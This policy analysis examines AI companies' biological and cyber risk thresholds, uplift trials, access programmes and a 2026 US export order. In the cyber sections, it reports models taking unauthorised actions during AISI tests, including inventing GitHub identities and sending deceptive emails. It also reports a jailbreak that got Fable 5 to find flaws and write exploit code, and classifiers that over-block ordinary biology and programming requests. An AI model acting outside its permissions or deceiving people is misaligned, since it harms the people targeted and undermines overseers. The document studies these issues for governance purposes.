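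CB-1 calls for safeguards that Anthropic labels AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards, watches for misuse, and protects the model's weights from theft.

For the public release, Anthropic added classifiers that passed biology questions to a less capable model. The CB-2 threshold did not require them, because Anthropic had decided that the model was below it, but Anthropic judged that extra caution was warranted. It still thought that a determined attempt by a highly capable state could have a significant chance of getting the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

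### The first crossings

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help these safeguards are meant to block. It applied them without having shown that the model was over the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI has since said it takes this approach when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a new threshold.

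In effect, both companies replaced the written threshold with an earlier one, under which a model needs safeguards once the company can no longer show that it is safe without them. This suits threats whose defences are slow to build, but it relies heavily on the tests. An easy test may make a model seem safe, and a test that most models now pass cannot rule out danger.

Caution also caused the companies little disruption in 2025, because they had safeguards ready and could release their models on schedule. OpenAI's response to a Critical model is much more disruptive, because it has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company may be much less willing to say "we cannot rule it out" if it would then have to stop work.

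Anthropic also changed its safeguards shortly before first using them. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, it decided that its ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It explained that its main worry about CBRN weapons was many people getting around the safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a trick that works on every request than through theft of the model. That reasoning may be right, but the change shows how easily a company can adjust a fixed threshold just before it applies.

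Crossing CB-1 has since become routine. Anthropic treated Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic says it may analyse a crossing in less detail when the necessary safeguards are already in place.

### What uplift trials have found

An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet or other ordinary tools. Early trials found little difference between the two groups. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND asked a dozen small teams to plan a biological attack over seven weeks. Some teams had an AI chatbot as well as the internet. Experts graded the plans and found no statistically significant difference between those made with AI and those made without it.

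OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Access to the model raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. Both trials used models that are far out of date, so they are useful mainly as a starting point.

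By 2025 the gains were larger, at least for written plans. For the release of Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial in which people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon, with eight to ten people in each group. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. Anthropic had estimated that uplift of up to 2.8 times kept the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was therefore just within the acceptable range, but the groups were too small for the company to be confident of that.

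A larger trial reached a similar result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

Results in a real laboratory were very different. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks resembled the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the AI group completed the key tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, or about four people versus five.

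The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success less likely. A good written plan evidently does not give someone hands-on skill. For a threshold about making weapons, this trial is much better evidence than a trial of planning.

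Laboratory trials are also slow. The novices finished in August 2025, and the results came out the following February. By then the companies had released better models, and open-weight developers had gained six months to catch up with the models in the trial. A company that waits for a laboratory trial before deciding whether a new model is dangerous could use up most of the adaptation buffer.

Few recent trials combine a large sample with a recent model. In the chemistry trial for Mythos 5, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. Three people are too few to show reliably what chemists can do without the model. Anthropic found significant uplift, but the attacks the chemists planned still faced problems of physics and scale that the model could not solve.

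### Vague wording

Two careful testers could disagree about whether the same results put a model over a threshold. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI does not say whether a model must help 0.01% of novices or all of them to count as High. If 20 million people had the relevant background, that would be the difference between 2,000 people and 20 million.

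Outsiders cannot easily settle such disagreements. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, find that companies often use private tests and give little justification for where they set their thresholds. The researchers tried to work out a common numerical minimum for biological risk, based on expected harm, but found too little evidence to support one. A review of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new lower threshold but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

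Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to apply to a model that could significantly help a team with expert support and moderate resources. Since 26 May 2026, it has applied only to a model that could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic (2026) says the new wording better fits the threat it is worried about. Anthropic called the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a record of companies' terms.

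Within weeks, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams but could not replace most kinds of top specialist. The old wording about significant help would have fitted the model better. But the revision also made the threshold easier to cross in one respect, by lowering the amount of damage that counts from far worse than COVID-19 to about as bad. It is therefore unclear whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, though the change in wording plainly affected the decision.

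### Trained users

Companies concentrate on novices because there are so many of them. But a trained person may get more out of the same model by asking better questions and noticing mistakes. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more useful help to people with more scientific expertise. In OpenAI's early trial, experts gained more than three times as much as students, though both gains could have been due to chance.

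The thresholds leave a gap. OpenAI's High threshold covers novices who want to make a known weapon, while most of its Critical threshold concerns experts who want to make a new one. Neither clearly covers a trained biologist who wants to make a known weapon. OpenAI's newer framework places a model in the lowest tier if it gives experts only minor uplift or lowers barriers for them. Anthropic's thresholds have a similar gap between people with basic training and teams that need a world-leading specialist.

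Trained biologists are much rarer than science graduates, but they are much closer to being able to make a weapon, so a small gain for them could matter as much as a large gain for a novice who still can't grow cells. To find out, companies would have to test people with several levels of training and compare the size of each gain and the number of people who might receive it.

### Crossing a threshold without much happening

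The response to crossing a threshold has also become less fixed. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls that each future level would require. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" and prefers to ask developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. This allows for better safeguards, but nobody can check in advance whether the company will do enough.

In February 2026 Anthropic also stopped promising to keep the risk from its models acceptable regardless of what its rivals did. It argued that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists ASL-3 protection at the chemical and biological thresholds among the promises Anthropic still makes regardless of its competitors. But much stronger security at CB-2 is only Anthropic's recommendation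 for the whole industry.

Google DeepMind also considers other companies' models, and may decide that releasing its own adds little risk if one with similar abilities and weaker safeguards is already public. This is often true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

In 2026 Bill Gates warned that AI had crossed dangerous thresholds that year, including the ability to help with biological attacks. Raj Panjabi agrees in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) that AI crossed a line, "but nothing followed", because nobody had decided in advance what should happen. Companies did add safeguards to their models. His criticism fits governments better, because they had no list of actions to take when a threshold was crossed.

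The companies' responses do little to build physical defences either. At CB-2, Anthropic would identify the most worrying threats and recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to them early. At Critical, OpenAI would contribute to better pandemic preparedness. Both responses would come too late for the defences that take longest to build. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its main ones. These could provide an earlier warning if the company shared the results with governments and governments acted on them.

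### The cost to biologists

Safeguards against biological weapons also block ordinary biology, because much of it looks similar to weapons work. Scientists who develop live vaccines have to grow the germ that causes the disease they want to prevent. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier detected one, an older and less capable model answered instead. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the breadth was deliberate. The alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while the company made the classifiers more precise.

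In August, Anthropic retrained the classifiers with more detailed rules about harmless uses. In its tests, Fable 5 then passed about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Most of the people affected had presumably been asking about things like symptoms, laboratory results or homework.

The remaining restrictions affect researchers more. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The harm to medicine could be considerable, but the 85% figure counts requests, not delayed experiments, so it does not measure that harm. Researchers can still use the weaker model, which is probably much better for most of them than having no AI.

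Staged access could reduce the burden on legitimate researchers. Anthropic now offers verified life scientists models with looser safeguards for biology. This helps people at established institutions most, since they can easily prove who they are. Students and researchers at small laboratories in poor countries may find this harder. Verification may also be easy for a skilled attacker with a respectable job.

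### A threshold with numbers

One way to make a threshold less vague is to state how many people a model has to help, and with what. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does this for a single scenario, in which one person or a very small group makes a virus that causes an epidemic. His report, published by GovAI, identifies three abilities that would weaken today's main technical barriers:

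- "Virus Discovery" means helping someone identify a virus that could cause an epidemic.
- "AI Lab Coach" means teaching someone the laboratory skills needed to make a virus.
- "AI Ops Coach" means helping someone plan and carry out an attack without being stopped.

A randomised trial would test whether a model crosses the Lab Coach threshold. It would cross if its help enabled an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. For the Ops Coach threshold, a panel of experts would grade the attack plans, much as RAND's graders did, and would have to judge them satisfactory.

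Righetti then estimates the effect of crossing both thresholds without added safeguards. About 20 million people have a suitable science degree, and he thinks the share of them who could make such a virus would rise from about 1% to 11%. Most of those able to make one would never try, and many who tried would fail. He estimates that the chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1% a year, and that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

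Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave their own figures. Their middle estimate was that the yearly chance would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, with 8,000 expected deaths, after AI crosses both thresholds. These figures are reassuringly close to Righetti's, but the reviewers were responding to his model, so their agreement is not fully independent. His range for the yearly chance after both thresholds runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the low end is the same as his central estimate for a world without such AI.

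The numbers are more useful for designing a test than for predicting deaths. Reliably detecting a rise from 1% to 11% would take roughly 100 people in each group, which is expensive but possible. Active Site's trial was almost that large. Its AI group did 1.4 percentage points worse than the other group, with a rough 95% range of about nine points worse to six points better. If the trial's tasks are representative, the models of mid-2025 had not reached the Lab Coach threshold.

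That answers a question the companies' wording leaves open. A rule based on Righetti's trial would also require more proof than the companies' own precautionary rule. Under it, the companies might not have needed the safeguards they added in 2025, which their own rule required. A trial could reasonably settle when to relax safeguards, since the company can keep them in place while the trial runs, but it is too slow to be the only basis for adding them.

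The proposal covers only one threat. Anthrax, chemical weapons and state programmes would need different tests. Even for viruses, a result of 9% of graduates would fall below the threshold and a result of 10% would reach it, though the danger would be almost the same.

### Triggers with agreed actions

Panjabi focuses more on what happens after a threshold is crossed. In 2023, H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the US national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi advised waiting because his team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases. Agreeing on the trigger in advance prevented a false alarm, and would also have made a real alarm hard to dismiss.

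He proposes the same discipline for AI and biology, with an action for each warning sign:

| What officials would watch for | What Panjabi wants done |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to overcome laboratory problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent experts test models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA company, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers of biological design tools add ways to mark and trace what the tools produce |
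| Proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | DNA companies, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of desktop DNA machines screen more thoroughly |

All three signs concern what people can do in a laboratory, so a model that merely answers a dangerous question would not trigger any of them. This avoids the weakness of the written tests, on which people using AI do very well but may not be able to make anything.

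However, the signs and actions are paired more loosely than in the bird flu example, because most of the actions have to happen before the sign appears. Officials can trace an AI-generated sequence only if the design tool has already marked it, and independent testers can discover what a novice can do only if they are already testing. These measures are better understood as things to build now. The list still lacks the decision that would follow the sign, such as withdrawing a model or paying for vaccines.

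Panjabi's signs may also come late. By the time someone orders a dangerous sequence, the model that designed it could be on thousands of computers. A government would therefore also need an earlier trigger based on test results, and could save its most costly actions for the signs Panjabi describes.

### Controls on physical steps

Some people doubt that thresholds for AI models are the right place to begin. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues found that studies of AI's biological risks were at an early stage, often speculative and limited in method. The evidence has improved since then, but Active Site's result partly supports this doubt. If laboratory skill is still the main obstacle, blocking a chatbot's answers prevents fewer attacks than its test scores suggest.

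Panjabi supports testing models, but also argues that AI has not removed the need for DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and that governments can reduce the risk at those points. He notes that a Senate bill to expand screening had not moved since January 2026.

Controls on these physical steps work even if an attacker uses an open-weight model that no company's threshold can restrict. They also interfere less with medical research, because a scientist can ask any question and only has to identify herself when ordering something dangerous. A false alarm at a DNA company delays one order, so it disrupts less research than an overcautious classifier, which can affect everyone who asks about a virus.

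Physical controls do little against a trained insider who already has the materials, and they depend on weapons staying difficult to make. Anthropic found that its model could already help experts with parts of the work, and automated laboratories may reduce the need for skilled laboratory workers. Governments could therefore rely more on physical controls while novices keep failing in laboratory trials, and restrict the models more tightly once novices begin to succeed.

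## How an adaptive approach works for cyberattack

In April 2026 Anthropic's written thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons but not cyberattacks. It still decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software.

That decision began the kind of cycle that an adaptive approach relies on. A developer measures what a model can do, gives it to defenders first, watches how people use it, then widens or narrows access and revises its rules for the next model. In June the US government intervened partway through this cycle without any agreed rules for doing so.

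### Company thresholds for cyberattack

OpenAI had two written levels for cyber ability, which Anterola and colleagues compare with its rivals' policies. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from one broad instruction. Google DeepMind has a single threshold, which a model reaches if its help with high-impact attacks adds severe expected harm.

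Anthropic once intended to set a cyber threshold too. An earlier version of its policy listed the ability to automate sophisticated, destructive attacks as a possible serious risk, but left the threshold and the safeguards undecided. In February 2026 the company dropped the category without deciding on either. A paper by Anterola and colleagues, dated 20 July, still described Anthropic as having no cyber threshold. The company continued to test its models' cyber abilities, but it had not committed to act on any of the results.

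Anthropic, which had no cyber threshold, was stricter that spring than OpenAI, which had one. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and limited a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted security companies and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Part of the reason is that Mythos Preview was the stronger model, at least on two new tests of how well models turn flaws into working attacks.

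Mythos Preview might even have counted as Critical under OpenAI's wording. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and had developed many of the related attacks with no human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. OpenAI's policy would halt further development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's looser approach let defenders start using its model straight away.

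However, nothing obliged Anthropic to be so careful. With a written threshold, its rivals, its customers and the government would have known what to expect from the next model, and a less cautious decision would have been easier to criticise.

### Measuring cyber ability

Testers often measure a model's cyber ability on a *range*, a simulated network where the model has to carry out a whole attack. This is harder than finding a single flaw. The UK's AISI has two ranges, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both.

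Anterola and colleagues use results from a range that imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. All the steps have to succeed, so the chance of finishing is the product of the chances at each step. If a model had the same chance at every step, a small improvement would make a large difference:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
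| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model that looks only slightly better on single tasks can therefore be much better at whole attacks. This helps explain why dangerous cyber abilities can seem to appear suddenly, and why a company should test for them often.

The range gives every model the same way into the network so that testers can compare results, so it doesn't measure how well a model breaks in. Anterola and colleagues consider it the best public stand-in for the kind of ability that the companies' thresholds describe, but not a direct estimate of how often real crimes would succeed.

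To translate an AI model's abilities into risk, an adaptive approach multiplies the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm each successful attack causes. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a public AI model doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected harm rises to 2,000 × 4% × $1 million = $80 million, so the model has added $60 million.

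Anterola and colleagues then adjust for how the developer releases the model, using a factor that is 1 for public access. If the factor for vetted access were 0.05, the added harm would fall to $3 million. If it were 2 for open weights, which users can copy and alter, the added harm would rise to $120 million. These factors are invented, and they say the evidence about the effect of release conditions is the weakest part of their model. An adaptive approach depends heavily on that effect, because changing who has access is its main tool.

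Testing can also cause harm. AISI found that models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests in July 2026, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included inventing identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. It has since begun building better network controls and live monitoring, which frequent testing of stronger models will need.

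### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders early access, on 7 April 2026. It named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organisations. Participants could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

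The first results came out on 22 May. Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

Anthropic gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects:

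| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security experts had checked it | 1,752 |
| The experts confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| The experts confirmed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to the maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| The maintainers had patched it | 75 |

The model was right that a flaw existed about nine times out of ten, but it often overrated the severity. If the same proportions hold for the flaws that nobody had yet checked, almost 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious. (Some of the 530 reports went directly to maintainers who had asked for them, so they rest on the model's own rating.)

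Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. The true figure was probably higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Most had received their reports recently, and by convention they have 90 days before the finder publishes the flaw. But some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Anthropic put the average time for a patch at two weeks. If that average covers only finished patches, it leaves out slow ones still under way.

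Companies fixed flaws in their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a separate product that runs on one of Anthropic's public models, patched more than 2,100 flaws. They could change the code themselves, whereas people who find flaws in open-source code often have to wait for a volunteer to fix them.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. They included power, water and healthcare organisations, which the first group mostly lacked. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months.

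Anthropic wrote on the same day that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong cyber safeguards. Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards, and the company, the US government, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break them. The work may have finished that week. But Anthropic had never stated what result would be good enough, so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had met a standard or the company had changed its mind.

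The release came nine weeks after Glasswing began. Many maintainers still had time left in their 90 days, so the safeguards had to keep attackers from using the model to find flaws that defenders already knew about but had not fixed.

Anthropic widened access again on 6 October. Security professionals can now apply for one of three levels of access, depending on their work, and Glasswing members have moved to the Specialized Access level. All three levels include the company's most capable models, with looser safeguards than ordinary users get. New models join the programme automatically, which makes it a more lasting arrangement than a list of partners for one model.

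### OpenAI's trusted access programme

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, started from a different view, that advanced cyber abilities should reach defenders broadly, with more access for users who have earned more trust (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). The first organisations it announced, on 16 April, included open-source security teams, independent researchers and large companies. Qualifying defenders got GPT-5.4-Cyber and later GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI made still more permissive in June.

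In an action plan at the end of April, OpenAI proposed extending the programme to federal, state and local governments, companies that protect many customers, and smaller operators of critical infrastructure, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. The plan's other aims included working with the government, protecting the models themselves and monitoring how people use them. OpenAI now offers defenders $1 billion in credits for *Daybreak*, its set of security tools.

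OpenAI's approach helps more defenders, but every new user is another possible source of leaks, and checking thousands of applicants is harder than checking 50. Anthropic's first approach was safer in that respect but left most defenders without access. The two approaches have since become more alike. Anthropic has introduced levels of access, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies at first, though the government had asked it to.

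### Monitoring and adjusting safeguards

Developers can also change what a model will do for the people who already have it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several layers of checks for that model. Automated classifiers inspect answers as the model writes them. In higher-risk cases, the system may pause while a larger model reviews the conversation, then withhold the answer if it breaks the rules. OpenAI may also review a user's other conversations if it finds suspicious activity.

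The wider review is especially useful for cyber risks, because attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. A request to find flaws in a program could come from its owner or from a thief. A month of requests about many unrelated companies' systems would be easier to judge. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate such patterns, although it admits customers dislike this.

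Users sometimes find *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. A jailbreak can be narrow, unlocking one kind of behaviour, or universal, unlocking many. Anthropic makes its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still gets nothing dangerous. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. As a result, the model refuses some ordinary requests from programmers.

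OpenAI also used tests to decide that GPT-5.6 Sol was below its Critical level. The model found both flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot cover every way of combining a model with other tools. It gave that uncertainty as one reason for adding safeguards and releasing the model in stages, even though the model was below the Critical level.

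### What the US government did in June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises its main parts. Officials would develop classified tests of cyber ability to identify "covered frontier models", and agree a voluntary process for developers to give the government and trusted partners early access to them. A new clearinghouse would help companies find and fix flaws. The order expressly did not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for releasing a model.

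Officials had until 1 August to design the process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models it covered, and developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

The government acted without waiting for the process. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, and the government learned of these findings.

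At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had to shut off both models for everyone because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. The order therefore cut off Americans too, although it did not formally ban them from using the models.

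Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the Anthropic models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied on export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the department took two new steps by treating an AI model itself as something it could control and treating use of a model over the internet as an export. Since 2009, the department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

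Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June so that approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 again, and lifted it on 30 June. Both models had been unavailable to most users for 18 days.

OpenAI, by contrast, received a request rather than a legal order. Two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got the model on 26 June. But OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else.

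OpenAI's restrictions were shorter than Anthropic's but ended later. Leicht and Phillips-Robins date the end of both to late June, but OpenAI did not launch GPT-5.6 publicly until 9 July, after more tests by the government's CAISI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the government had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official denied this, saying that companies needed no permission and the testing was voluntary.

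### Adaptation or improvisation

Some of the events in June resemble an adaptive approach. The government reacted to new information, restored access for defenders first and then for the public, and ended its restrictions once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. In about two weeks, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Many other products would be hard to repair so quickly. The new classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests, so Anthropic will have to keep adjusting it.

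The evidence behind the order was much weaker. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including a small one of its own and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company, could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. If that is right, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Testing before the order was issued might therefore have made the order unnecessary.

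Anthropic played down the problem and had an obvious interest in doing so. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

The government had a reasonable argument for acting before it was sure, because a narrow jailbreak may be the first sign of a worse one and officials could not know in an afternoon how far the technique would go. That would justify a short pause for testing, but it does not explain why the order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those in allied countries, or why vetted defenders also initially lost access to Mythos 5.

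Officials had also skipped steps that might have revealed these problems. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's export control chief, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order.

The terms that ended the order left the rules just as unclear. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for restoring them and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Other developers could not tell from the case which jailbreak would lead to controls on their own models.

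The response in June was therefore mostly improvised, although it led to better safeguards and a quick reversal. Under an adaptive system, companies would have known beforehand what evidence could lead to a restriction, who would check that evidence and how the restriction would end.

The framework that officials completed in August fills only some of these gaps. They presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, but that a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. In September someone involved told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*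 which models it covered and who could see it.

There is good reason to keep the tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train a model to pass. But the government could still publish the level a model has to reach and what happens when it does.

### Helping weaker defenders

Four days before the Commerce Department's order, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argued in *Beyond Glasswing* that developers and governments were focusing too much on who should be kept away from powerful models. Restricting access gives defenders time, but a hospital with no security staff may be no safer when that time runs out. They compared this to China's experience with COVID-19. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but too few elderly people were effectively vaccinated when the controls ended, and many died.

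Ee and Kraprayoon propose a cyber defence programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine effort. It would begin by deciding whom to help first. It could start with companies that protect many others, such as cloud providers and firms that run security for their customers, or with services where an attack would do most damage, such as water, power, transport and communications. Ee and Kraprayoon also suggest considering how long each service would take to recover, since a power grid with good fail-safes may be back in hours while a damaged water plant could take days.

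The next task is to turn a general model into a tool these organisations can use. A water utility can't safely let an AI agent experiment on its pumps, but national laboratories could build realistic simulations of the control systems, where engineers could test a tool before using it on real equipment. The US health research agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on a similar effort for hospitals, which includes simulated hospital networks for testing automatic repairs.

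Even good tools need people to install and supervise them, so Ee and Kraprayoon propose paying for teams of engineers to work inside organisations that cannot hire their own. They think the market will not provide this, because small hospitals and utilities have little money and varied needs, and training enough specialists could take years.

If training takes years and other developers catch up within months, the programme cannot finish during the head start from any one model. Governments would therefore have to fund it continuously, before they know what the next model can do. The quickest gains would probably come from companies that already protect many customers, because one improved product can help thousands of organisations that don't use the model themselves.

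Companies and the government have partly accepted the argument. Anthropic's second group of partners included water and healthcare organisations, OpenAI plans to reach smaller infrastructure operators, and the June order told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. Most of the help is still access to models. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If 200,000 of them shared OpenAI's $1 billion equally, each would get $5,000 in credits, which would not pay anyone to install what the model recommended. Anthropic's first $100 million averaged roughly $2 million for each of about 50 organisations, many of which already had large security teams.

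### What an adaptive system needs

An adaptive system needs measurement fast enough to affect decisions. Tests of models already meet this standard fairly well, since CAISI checked Anthropic's new safeguards within weeks. Measurement of defences is less developed. Anthropic's counts of flaws found, reported and patched are a good start, but they don't cover what happens after the maintainer releases a patch. A developer deciding whether to widen access also needs to know how many hospitals and utilities have installed the patch.

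Someone must also have the authority to act on the results, and that authority has to suit the problem. Export controls took effect quickly, but they sort users by nationality, which is a poor indicator of whether someone is an attacker. A more suitable power would let officials require a company to limit a particular ability to vetted users until it had fixed a jailbreak. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a clear and fair process. A voluntary framework works only while companies cooperate, and in June the government showed that it might compel them anyway.

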